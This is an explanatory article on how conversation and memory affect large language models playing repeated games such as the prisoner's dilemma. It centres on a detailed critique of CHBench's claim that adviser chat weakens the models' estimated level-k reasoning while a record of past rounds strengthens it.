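# How conversation and memory change the play of language models in repeated games

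## What can a language model remember when it plays the same game many times?

In a repeated game, the same players play many rounds, so they can respond to each other's earlier moves. Social scientists and biologists use such games to study why self-interested players cooperate and what makes cooperation break down. In the last few years, researchers have also had large language models play them. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue any text it is given, which is called the prompt. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) test how these models handle give and take because people increasingly rely on them for decisions that affect others.

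A language model does not remember earlier rounds of a game on its own. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, describe the models as "inherently stateless", meaning that each request starts with no trace of the one before. The experimenter's software therefore has to put the history into the prompt every round, and the model has no access to any earlier events the software leaves out. Training gives the model no information about what its current opponent has done, but it does provide general knowledge, including from decades of writing about these games. For that reason, Pal and colleagues label the moves L and R and avoid the usual vocabulary.

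### What stands in the prompt

Suppose a model has played three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the game that most of these experiments use. Here L is the cooperative move, the one that serves both players if both make it. R is defection, which serves oneself at the other's cost. A prompt for round 4, in the manner of Pal and colleagues but shorter, might look like this:

> You and another player each choose L or R at the same time, over several rounds. If you both choose L, you each earn 3 points. If you both choose R, you each earn 1 point. If your choices differ, the player who chose R earns 5 points and the player who chose L earns 0. In round 1, you both chose L and each earned 3 points. In round 2, you chose L and earned 0 points, and the other player chose R and earned 5. In round 3, you both chose R and each earned 1 point. It is now round 4. Reply with one letter.

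The history length is the number of recent rounds that the prompt lists, and it matters a good deal even in this three-round example. With a history length of 1, the model sees only round 3, in which both players defected, and cannot tell who defected first. With a history length of 2, it also sees that the other player defected in round 2 while it cooperated. It needs a history length of 3 to see that the other player cooperated in round 1.

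Studies differ widely in how many past rounds they show the model. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the number from 0 to 80, while *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) fixes it at ten. Pal and colleagues list every earlier round when two models play each other for ten rounds. They also describe an earlier study by Phelps and Russell in which GPT-3.5 saw only the latest round because the programming interface kept nothing older.

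A list of moves and points also omits the reasons behind the moves. Liu and colleagues ask their models to write out their reasoning before they answer, but the history in the next prompt holds only actions and payoffs. If a model's reasoning in round 3 sets out a plan to punish once and then forgive, the round 4 prompt doesn't include that plan, and the model can at best infer it from its own moves. Goodyear and colleagues also test a fuller format, which puts the whole transcript, including the model's earlier answers, back into the prompt each time.

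Because the prompt is the model's only memory, an experimenter can also invent past rounds. Pal and colleagues asked each of five models 50 times for its opening move, and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round, without playing any rounds. GPT-4o cooperated every time after mutual cooperation and never after any other outcome. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated after every outcome except the one in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. The model sees the same text whether a round was invented or played, so these answers fully describe how it plays when it sees only the previous round.

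Researchers have added three kinds of text to the prompt: the record of past rounds, conversation, and persistent memory. Conversation takes two forms. In adviser chat, the model talks before its move with a second model that is not a player in the game. In cheap talk, the players exchange non-binding messages, so one can write "I will play L if you do" and then play something else without penalty. Persistent memory is text that survives the end of a game and enters the prompt in later games, such as a note that a certain opponent retaliates quickly.

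Some of these texts are more reliable than others. Software writes the record, so what it contains is accurate. An opponent's message may be a lie, and an adviser may reason badly. A note that a model writes for its own later use can contain a misreading of the opponent, which the model then carries into the next game with nothing alongside it to correct it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). The story about two prisoners came later, from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the payoffs to psychologists. Pal and colleagues use the standard points, with the row player's points first:

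| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the move that earns a player the most points, given what they expect the other player to do. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is the best response in both cases, so a player can choose it without predicting the other's move. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

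The exact payoffs matter less than their order. Liu and colleagues use payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, which create the same dilemma. For repeated play, experimenters usually also require that steady cooperation earn more than taking turns exploiting each other. The game described here meets that condition, since steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and taking turns earns an average of 2.5.

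### When cooperation can last

Repetition changes the answer because a defection now can cost something later. How much it costs depends on the chance, p, that another round follows. Take an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, a strategy that game theorists call GRIM. A player who always cooperates with this opponent expects

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p).

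A player who defects at once collects 5, and then 1 in every round that follows:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p / (1 − p).

Cooperation yields at least as many points as betrayal when 3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p, or p ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the gain from a single betrayal, and the denominator is the difference between the betrayal and punishment payoffs. At p = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and betrayal 14. At p = 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 points and betrayal 5.25.

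The threshold of 0.5 applies to the harshest possible punishment, and gentler strategies deter defection only if the game is more likely to continue. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. An opponent who defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. Defecting once therefore earns more unless 3 + 3p ≥ 5, that is, unless the chance p of another round is at least two thirds. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy, known as Forgiver, is gentler still, since it offers cooperation again after a round of mutual defection. A constant defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on against it. That averages 3, the same as steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so the defector comes out ahead in any game that might end. Pal and colleagues accordingly find that Forgiver is an equilibrium strategy in an endless game but not in a game with any chance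 of ending.

None of these strategies needs much memory. Tit-for-tat needs only the opponent's last move. GRIM also needs only one round, provided that the record includes the player's own move. It defects if either player defected in the last round, and that defection makes it defect again in the next. Tit-for-two-tats needs two rounds because it defects only after the opponent has defected twice in a row. With a history length of 0, none of these strategies is possible, because a player who cannot see past moves cannot reward or punish them. In theory, then, the most important increase in memory is from no record to one round, and none of these strategies requires a record of 80 rounds.

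The condition does not guarantee cooperation, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of p. Still, in laboratory games with people, Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found significantly less opportunistic play when the game ended at random than when its length was fixed. In a survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) report that cooperation is more likely where an equilibrium can support it.

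Language models are less consistent. When Pal and colleagues raised the stated chance that the game would stop after each round from 1% to 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's cooperative openings fell from 49 in 50 to 10 in 50, much as theory suggests. Claude Sonnet 4's answers did not change. Merely mentioning the chance can also change how a model plays, but the effect is inconsistent. Pal and colleagues report that Akata and colleagues saw GPT-4 defect in every round once they told it of even a very small chance of ending, whereas the later GPT-4o kept cooperating.

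### When the players know the last round

All of this depends on there being a possible next round. Suppose both players know the game has exactly ten rounds. Nobody can be punished after round 10, so each player does best to defect in that round. Since both will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, each does best to defect in round 9 as well. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to the start. This argument, called backward induction, rules out cooperation in a game of any known length.

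People seldom play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. The argument against this requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, and sure that the other is sure, and so on. If a player thinks the opponent might be playing tit-for-tat, cooperating until near the end can be sensible.

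Pal and colleagues tried both settings on their five models, in all fifteen pairings. When told that the game would last *at least* ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told that it would last *exactly* ten, four of the five still cooperated in every round, and GPT-5 defected only in round 10. The four cooperators missed the first step of the induction, which is to defect in the last round because that earns more whatever the opponent does. GPT-5 took that step but not the second, which is to defect in round 9 as well. Against a partner that cooperates to the end, its play earns 32 points instead of 30, and no strategy could do better against GRIM. Against its own copy it earns 28, and it could have earned 30 by defecting from round 9 on.

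A study's cooperation figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what its prompt revealed about when the game would end. Liu and colleagues tell the models that there is a 99% chance of another round. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* runs thirty rounds but tells the models only that there is a good chance the game will continue. Cooperation can be a good strategy in both settings, but if the last round is announced, a model that defects late may simply be reasoning well.

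### The other games

Several experiments go beyond the prisoner's dilemma, partly to check that a result does not hang on one famous set of payoffs.

| Game | What the players do | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | Each keeps a sum or pays it into a pot, which grows and goes to all in equal shares | Keeping pays the individual more, though all gain if all pay in |
| Trust game | One player hands over money, which grows on the way; the other decides how much to return | The second player gains by returning nothing, so the first has reason to send nothing |
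| Traveler's dilemma | Two players each claim a sum; both get the lower claim, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and a penalty for the higher | Undercutting the other by one step pays, all the way down |
| Stag hunt | Two hunters go for a stag, which takes both, or for a hare, which takes one | The stag pays most, but only if the partner comes too |
| Snowdrift | Two stranded drivers each shovel or wait | Each would rather the other shovelled, yet shovelling alone beats staying stuck |
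| Rock-paper-scissors | Each picks one of three signs, and each sign beats one other | One player's gain is the other's loss, so only an unpredictable mix is safe |

In the stag hunt, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In the example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, so a hunter has reason to desert only if he doubts that his partner will come. Snowdrift, which has the same structure as chicken, rewards doing the opposite of the other player.

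Liu and colleagues use the first three games in the table as well as the prisoner's dilemma. Their trust game differs from the usual one. Both players choose at the same time, and each earns 10 if both cooperate or 4 if both defect. One player can get 20 by betraying a cooperator, but the other would get only 6 and so has no incentive to do so.

In all four games, the threat of permanent punishment can sustain cooperation if another round is likely enough. The chance of another round must be at least 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma, and 0.625 for the tempted player in the trust game. The prompts put that chance at 0.99, so if models stop cooperating, the incentives did not force them to.

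### What cooperation rate and payoff measure

Most studies report the cooperation rate, which is the share of moves that are cooperative, and the average payoff, which is the number of points a player earns per round. Both are easy to compute but can be misleading about how well a model reasons.

A high cooperation rate may simply reflect bad play. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama-2, given a record of up to 100 rounds, played against an opponent that always defected. After round 50, the model began to cooperate unconditionally. With the payoffs above, it would earn 0 points a round by cooperating, when it could earn 1 by defecting.

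A player's payoff depends heavily on its opponent. A player that always defects does no reasoning against either opponent, but it earns 5 a round from an unconditional cooperator and little more than 1 from tit-for-tat. Some studies therefore use several fixed opponents. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) pairs its model with four fixed strategies and, separately, with an identical copy of itself.

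Models with perfect scores can also differ in strategy. In the open-ended games of Pal and colleagues, every pair of models had a cooperation rate of 100% and earned 3 points a round. But GPT-4o would never have cooperated again after a defection, while Claude Sonnet 4 would have resumed cooperating after a round of mutual defection. The games did not reveal this difference because no model defected.

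Models can have a low cooperation rate and still earn a high average payoff. In the traveler's dilemma of Liu and colleagues, players claim 2, 3, 4 or 5, and only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. When Llama 4 Scout saw one past round and gave no written reasoning, it had a cooperation rate of 0.2% and an average payoff of 4.00 out of a possible 5. Both copies probably claimed 4 nearly every time, which gave them a fairly good payoff but didn't count as cooperation.

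Small technical rules also affect the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, the software counts a reply as a defection if it cannot read it after one retry, so a model that formats its answers badly looks selfish. Some experiments add finer measures. One is the reasoning level, the number of steps of "I expect that you will" reasoning that best fits a player's moves. Another is the switching rate, the share of rounds in which a player's move differs from its previous one.

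## Does chat weaken strategic reasoning while memory strengthens it?

*CHBench*, a study that Liu, Du, Wang and Shen released in August 2025, is the source of the claim that conversation makes a language model a worse strategist and memory makes it a better one. The claim is based on the reasoning levels of six models, which the researchers estimated from the models' moves in fifteen games. They repeated the exercise after giving the models an adviser to talk to or a record of past rounds to read. Most models' levels fell with an adviser, and all of them rose with a record.

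The August 2025 version appears to be the current one, since *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) still cites it a year later. Its data leave little doubt that an adviser and a record change the models' moves, but it is much less clear that they change how well the models reason. Most of the doubt comes from the way moves are converted into reasoning levels.

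### The experiment

The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-chat, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-Max. All are from the GPT-4o generation and well behind the models of late 2026. Each played the other five and a copy of itself. Of the fifteen games, ten give each player two moves and five give each player three. Both players face the same payoffs in ten of the fifteen games and have different roles in the other five.

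Every game lasted thirty rounds. The baseline prompt lists the points that both players get for each pair of moves, the number of rounds, and the current round. The models had to reply with one number and no other text, so they could not reason in writing. The prompt contains no goal, such as earning as many points as possible. It also contains no record of earlier rounds, so the models could not base their moves on what had happened in them.

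In the chat condition, each player first talked with its own adviser. The player sent two messages and got a reply to each, with a limit of 50 words per message or reply. It then made its thirty moves with that conversation in the prompt. Opponents never talked to each other, so the result applies to adviser chat, not cheap talk.

In the memory condition, the prompt instead listed both players' moves and points from earlier rounds. CHBench calls this record memory, although it is not persistent memory. The main version showed the full record, and a further test showed only ten rounds. A fourth condition gave the models both an adviser and a record.

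### How moves become levels

A player's level is the number of steps of reasoning they take about the other player. The standard illustration is the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, so their average pick is 50. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22, and so on towards the equilibrium of 0. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) report that the average in real groups usually falls between 20 and 35, so most people seem to stop after a step or two.

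CHBench fits two versions of this idea, both long established in research on people. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, give clean definitions of each. In the Level-K model, a level-0 player chooses among n moves with equal probability. A player at level k, for k of 1 or more, makes a best response to level k − 1, but errs with probability εₖ. If b of the n moves are best responses, the probability of a move a is

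π₀(a) = 1/n at level 0,

πₖ(a) = (1 − εₖ)/b if a is a best response to level k − 1,

πₖ(a) = εₖ/(n − b) if it is not.

The model treats the observed moves as a mixture, with a share αₖ coming from each level:

P(a) = α₀π₀(a) + α₁π₁(a) + α₂π₂(a) + …

The mean level is α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ and so on.

In a hypothetical prisoner's dilemma, 40% of moves come from level 0 and 60% from level 1. Level 0 plays at random, so it defects half the time. The best response to a random player is to defect, and level 1 does so 90% of the time and errs the other 10%. The predicted share of defections is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and the mean level is 0.6.

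The Poisson model removes the errors and ties the shares of all the levels to a single number, τ, which is also the mean level:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

Its players also think differently. A level-k player does not assume that everyone else is exactly one level down. It expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true proportions to each other, so that the expected share of level h is

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

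With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the beauty contest, it therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks about 27, compared with 22 in the Level-K model.

To fit either model, a researcher searches for the parameters that make the observed moves most probable. The probability of a whole set of moves is the product of the probabilities of the single moves, and the search maximises its logarithm:

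log L = the sum, over all games and all moves, of log P(a).

If a player defects in 74 of 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the product of the predicted probabilities is P⁷⁴(1 − P)²⁶, where P is the predicted probability of defecting. This product is largest at P = 0.74, which is exactly the value that the parameters in the Level-K example give. In the Poisson model, level 0 chooses at random and every higher level defects, so the predicted share of defections is 1 − f(0)/2. That share equals 0.74 when f(0) is 0.52, which makes τ about 0.65.

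However, many other parameter values fit those hundred moves just as well. With no errors, 52% at level 0 and 48% at level 1 also give 74% defection, and the mean level is then 0.48. If every move comes from level 1 and the error rate is 26%, the mean level is 1. If the 60% in the first example are at level 4 instead of level 1, the predicted moves stay the same, but the mean level is 2.4. Moves in one game of this kind therefore cannot identify a player's level. That requires several different games in which different levels predict different moves.

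### What CHBench found

CHBench's main fits allow levels from 0 to 4. GPT-4o's mean level in the Level-K fit was 1.10 at baseline, 0.60 after the adviser chat and 1.18 with the record. CHBench reports the same trend in the fits that stop at level 3, and the table gives the levels of all six models in those fits.

| Model | Level-K: baseline | Level-K: chat | Level-K: record | Poisson: baseline | Poisson: chat | Poisson: record |
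|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The record helped the models with low baselines most. Qwen-Max's level in the Poisson fit tripled, while GPT-4o and Gemini hardly improved. CHBench interprets their small gains as a sign that they already had a stable strategy. The record also narrowed the range of the six models' levels in the Poisson fit, from 0.20–0.64 to 0.57–0.68. More history generally meant a higher level, but some models reached a higher level with ten rounds than with the full record.

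DeepSeek was an exception to the chat result, as its level rose after it talked to an adviser, from 0.44 to 0.75 in one fit and from 0.36 to 0.59 in the other. Its low baseline does not explain the rise, because Qwen-Max and GPT-4o mini also started low and their levels fell.

A second exception appears only when the ceiling on levels in the Level-K fit changes. For the same moves, Qwen-Max's mean level under chat falls from 0.50 to 0.20 with a ceiling of 3, but rises from 0.73 to 1.14 with a ceiling of 5. The higher ceiling also changes the ranking, putting Llama's baseline of 1.56 above GPT-4o's 1.53. CHBench considers a ceiling of 5 too high because it overfits, and warns against comparing mean levels between fits with different ceilings. Those points are fair, but a conclusion about whether an adviser hurt a given model should not depend on whether the analyst allows for a fifth step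 of reasoning that hardly any of the players take.

The gain from the record is more consistent. All six models rise in all four of these fits, regardless of the ceiling or formula used. GPT-4o rises by less than 0.01 in the first, though, so the claim that memory strengthens reasoning applies mainly to the other models.

The absolute levels deserve very little weight. GPT-4o's baseline in the Poisson fit is 0.64 with a ceiling of 3 and 1.90 with a ceiling of 5. Estimates for people vary nearly as much. Camerer and colleagues suggest that 1.5 works for many games, but Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the same model to ten published data sets and got a 99% interval of 0.51 to 0.59. Depending on which estimates are compared, GPT-4o reasons either less deeply than people or more than three times as deeply.

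Fitting such levels to language models also predates CHBench. Lee and Kader (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, applied both kinds of model to six language models, using the beauty contest and two other games designed to reveal levels. Most of the six struggled with the higher steps. CHBench added the comparison between prompts, which depends more heavily on the games.

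### When cooperation looks like random play

In the prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects, because defection is the best response to anything the level below might do. In the model, cooperation can come only from level 0, which plays at random, or from errors. So if an adviser persuades a player to cooperate in every round, the estimated amount of random play has to rise, even though always cooperating is not random.

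The same thing can happen in games where cooperation is a good strategy. In the stag hunt, a partner who chooses at random hunts the stag half the time. If a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and hunting the stag alone 0, then hunting the stag is worth 2 on average, so a level-1 player hunts hares. A level-2 player expects that and hunts hares too. Two players who both hunt the stag are in equilibrium and earn the best result in the game, yet by this measure they are not reasoning at all.

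Level 0 is a technical convenience. Camerer and colleagues call uniform random play "a placeholder assumption" and use it to keep every move possible. If the model assigned zero probability to a move that someone made, the whole product of probabilities would be zero and the fit would fail. A high share of level 0 may therefore reflect carelessness or any consistent way of playing that the higher levels don't cover.

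CHBench suggests that chat lowers the level of reasoning because cooperative models are more inclined to adopt their partner's suggestions, which leads to strategies that are "more cooperative yet potentially suboptimal". If so, the drop is partly due to how level is defined.

The payoffs fit this reading. In CHBench's tables, the average payoff across all pairings is 2.15 points a round at baseline, 2.41 after the adviser chat and 2.48 with the record. All six models earned more with an adviser than without. GPT-4o's payoff rose from 2.27 to 2.55 with an adviser, slightly more than the 2.52 it earned with the record, while its measured level fell by almost half. Llama earned 2.06 at baseline, 2.20 with the record and 2.47 with an adviser, so the adviser raised its payoff much more than the record did.

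Higher payoffs do not prove good reasoning, because random play by both sides can also raise the average. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, two players who each toss a coin average 2.25 points a round, while two who always defect get 1. CHBench sensibly avoids using payoffs as its main measure because they vary so much with the opponent. Still, it is odd to conclude that "chat significantly degrades strategic reasoning" when every model got higher payoffs with chat.

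In the chat condition the players had no record of earlier play, so a model that cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma gave up points with no prospect of getting anything back. CHBench is right to count this as a mistake if the model was trying to maximise its own score, but not if it wanted a good result for both players. The baseline prompt doesn't say which aim the model should have, and we can't infer it from the moves alone.

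Even apart from cooperation, CHBench's games distinguish poorly between levels. Ten of them have only two moves, so some of levels 1 to 4 must make the same move. In snowdrift, if level 1 waits, level 2 shovels, level 3 waits and level 4 shovels, so a player could go from level 4 to level 2 without any change in its predicted moves. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't separate the levels at all. All three signs have the same expected payoff against a random player, so level 1 also plays at random, and so does every higher level.

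Zhang and Sarkar make this criticism of the whole line of work, including CHBench. They require every level up to the highest one tested to lead to a different move, and they give an example of how easily a game can fail this requirement. Two players divide a pool of items, and each gets what it claims only if the claims fit together. If level 0 claims some bundle, level 1 does best to claim everything else. Level 2 then claims the rest, which is level 0's original bundle, so an observer who sees that claim cannot tell whether the player reasoned zero steps or two.

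In one game that meets the requirement, each player asks for between 50 and 70 points and receives that amount. Asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24, and asking for exactly 1 less earns 8. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10, so a single request is enough to identify a player's level.

CHBench's choice of maximum level shows what goes wrong without such games. The study settled on level 4 partly because the fitted strategies for levels 3 and 4 were almost identical. This means that more levels would not improve the fit, but also that the fit can move weight between levels 3 and 4 with almost no effect on how well it matches the data, and each shift changes the mean level. Under chat, the Level-K fit placed most of its weight on levels 0 and 2, with little on level 3. It seems more likely that those two strategies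 together happened to reproduce the model's moves than that conversation made it mix random play with exactly two steps of reasoning.

CHBench's Level-K model treats a wrong move the same whether it loses the player one point or ten. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five models on 13,863 choices that people made in 142 games, and the best predictions overall came from one that combines levels of reasoning with errors that become rarer as they lose the player more points. If an adviser led a language model to choose slightly worse moves in games with little at stake, this combined model would show a small change where CHBench's would show a large one.

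A player's level depends on both what it believes about its opponent and how many steps it can reason. A player who could take ten steps but expects the opponent to choose at random will correctly play at level 1. Zhang and Sarkar tested reasoning ability separately from beliefs by telling four newer models the opponent's level and asking for the correct reply. Across target levels from 1 to 10, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the exact move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short at the higher levels, though it computed the best responses correctly in the steps it took.

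CHBench's models saw no description of the opponent, so a mean level near 1 may reflect an uninformed guess about the opponent rather than the limit of what the model could work out. A conversation with an adviser could easily change that guess. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) treats the context of a game as a confounder for a similar reason, and tries to control for it before comparing how deeply models reason.

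### What a record changes

Every model's level rose when it could see past rounds, but a level is a poor description of how a model plays with that information. The fitting method multiplies the probabilities of single moves, which treats each move as independent of the others. That is roughly true at baseline, where the prompts differ only in the round number. When a model can see past rounds, its move in round 20 may depend on all nineteen rounds before it.

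A tit-for-tat player's estimated level can change greatly with its opponent, even though its strategy stays the same. Against an opponent who always defects in a thirty-round prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates once and defects 29 times, which looks like level 1 or above with a rare error. Against an opponent who always cooperates, it never defects, which the model can fit only as level 0 or a very high error rate.

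The models CHBench fits were not designed for repeated play. Wright and Leyton-Brown's study is limited by its title to unrepeated games, and it leaves out models of learning. The abstract of the survey *Cognitive Hierarchy* describes the Poisson model as a way to predict one-shot games and the "initial conditions in repeated games", before players can learn from what happens.

Learning is a simpler explanation for why the levels rose. A player with a record of the game can notice which of its moves earned the most and repeat it. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player will tend to drift towards defection, and so look like a level-1 player without having thought about what the opponent expects. Human groups do something similar in the beauty contest. Camerer and colleagues note that when the same group plays several times, the average moves close to 0. This can happen because players see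 that low numbers win, even if their reasoning gets no deeper.

CHBench reports that the record shifted weight from level 0 to the higher levels. Better reasoning could explain this, but this sort of learning could explain it equally well. Greater consistency could too, because a model that can see its earlier moves may repeat a good one more reliably. The difference may not matter much to someone who wants the model to play well, but it matters for the claim that memory strengthens strategic *reasoning*, particularly in a new game where there is no record yet.

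The study's evidence that its measure is robust has a related weakness. CHBench calculated how much each model's level varied between opponents, found variances below 0.1 in its main fits, and concluded that the models do not change their strategies much when the opponent changes. But in the baseline and chat conditions, the prompt contains nothing about the opponent, so the models could not have adapted to it. The variance there can only reflect chance differences in sampling or in what an adviser said. Only the conditions with a record test the conclusion, and there a low variance is a problem for the study, because a model that made good use of the record should play differently against different opponents.

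A model in which the players learn would fit better. Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, extend the model to games that unfold over time, so players revise their beliefs about each other's levels as they see more moves. The level-2 player from the Poisson example starts out believing that the opponent is at level 0 with probability 0.4 and at level 1 with probability 0.6. If the opponent defects in a prisoner's dilemma, the probability of level 0 falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, because a level-0 player defects half the time and a level-1 player always does. After a second defection it falls to about 0.14. A single cooperative move would raise it to 1, because only level-0 players ever cooperate in this model.

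In the prisoner's dilemma these beliefs make no difference to the best response, but in many other games they do. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) also provides a way to test whether players update their beliefs. It constructs one likelihood function for players who do and another for players who do not, and the two can be compared on the same data. Fitting both to CHBench's moves would test the record's effect much more directly than comparing mean levels.

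Language models may not update their reasoning as they play. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that a model picks a level of reasoning that suits the general type of game and then keeps it. The evidence comes from Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes playing a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. People typically start by contributing about half their money and then gradually contribute less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size.

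That suggests the models responded less to experience than people do, but it is weaker evidence about their levels of reasoning. Each token contributed to the pot in Teo's game returns 0.4 to the contributor, while a token kept is worth 1, so a player at any level above 0 should contribute nothing from the first round. Steady generosity therefore fits a fixed level of 1 or 2 no better than it fits a changing level. The models were also smaller than most of those in CHBench, and they played only one type of game. Teo's result gives reason to doubt that a record of past play always prompts strategic learning, but it does not refute the rise that CHBench measured.

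The closest check with current models comes from Zhang and Sarkar. Instead of describing the opponent to the model, they let it look up thirty of the opponent's past moves, as many as a full CHBench game contains. When the opponent's moves were least noisy, the four models still chose the exact move in 81% to 91% of trials in the game with requests between 50 and 70, but in only 10% to 18% in an auction and under 3% in a bargaining game. These results don't contradict CHBench, because they compare a record with a clear description rather than with nothing. But they show that a record of thirty moves can be very useful in one game and almost useless in another, a difference that an average over fifteen games conceals.

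### Why might an adviser do harm?

CHBench suggests that models "may" go along with their partner, which is plausible and would be easy to check. When a conversation recommends a move, one could count how often the player then makes it, and how often it would have made it anyway. A stricter test would have the adviser recommend defection in half of the games. If the models are simply compliant, their strategic reasoning levels in the prisoner's dilemma should then go up.

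The paper's prompts allow another explanation. The baseline prompt names no goal, but the chat prompts say that the adviser wants to help the player "achieve the best possible outcome". A model could well take that to mean the best outcome for both players, particularly as the rules list the points of both. The chat prompts also describe the adviser as highly intelligent and always eager to help, which gives the model a reason to defer to it. The chat condition therefore adds a conversation, a goal and a reason for deference all at once. A baseline that included the goal but no conversation would have separated at least the effects of those two.

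The prompts also confuse the two roles. The template for the adviser's replies tells it that it wants to assist "your advisor", so each model's prompt presents the other as the adviser. CHBench gave the models names to prevent confusion over who "you" refers to, and reports that models often misread such references without names. The names may have been enough to keep the roles clear, but if each model believes it is talking to an expert, the two might agree rather quickly.

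A different explanation is that conversation itself makes models less accurate, whatever anyone says in it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. In its experiments, a simulated user gave the instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem in pieces, revealing at most one per turn. Fifteen models scored an average of 39% lower across six kinds of task than when they received the full instructions at once. The loss appeared even in two-turn conversations, about the length of CHBench's.

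Most of that loss came from unreliability. The models' best attempts were only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts on the same task grew much wider. Laban and colleagues attribute this to models guessing at missing details, giving a full answer too early, and then relying on that answer when new information contradicts it. If something similar happened in CHBench, the moves would become more erratic and the fit would show more level 0 play, as it did.

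The models went wrong on the tasks because they did not yet have all the information they needed, whereas CHBench's players see the complete rules and payoffs in every prompt, along with the full conversation. The habit of sticking to an early answer could still carry over. The player speaks first, and if it uses its 50 words to announce a plan, that plan stays in the prompt for all thirty rounds.

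Newer work also makes it harder to attribute the problem to a general weakness of models in conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models lose track of what the user wants, not how to do the task. If so, a game with full rules should cause little trouble unless the goal is unclear, and CHBench's prompts leave the goal vague. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even frontier models do worse over several turns. But they also trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to behave in a long conversation as they would if given the whole task at once. These models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance, so the gap is not an unavoidable effect of conversation.

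DeepSeek's results are hard to explain if conversation is harmful in itself. The conversation may have served as written reasoning, because the decision prompt allowed no explanation and the exchange with the adviser was the only place where a model could set out the payoffs in words. Zhang and Sarkar found that their four models were more accurate when their reasoning explicitly considered what the opponent expected of them. For Qwen 3.6 27B, accuracy was 30% in those trials and 12% in the others. They did not assign models to reason this way, so easier trials may have prompted such reasoning more often. Still, the finding suggests that the effect of a conversation depends on whether it addresses the opponent's likely move.

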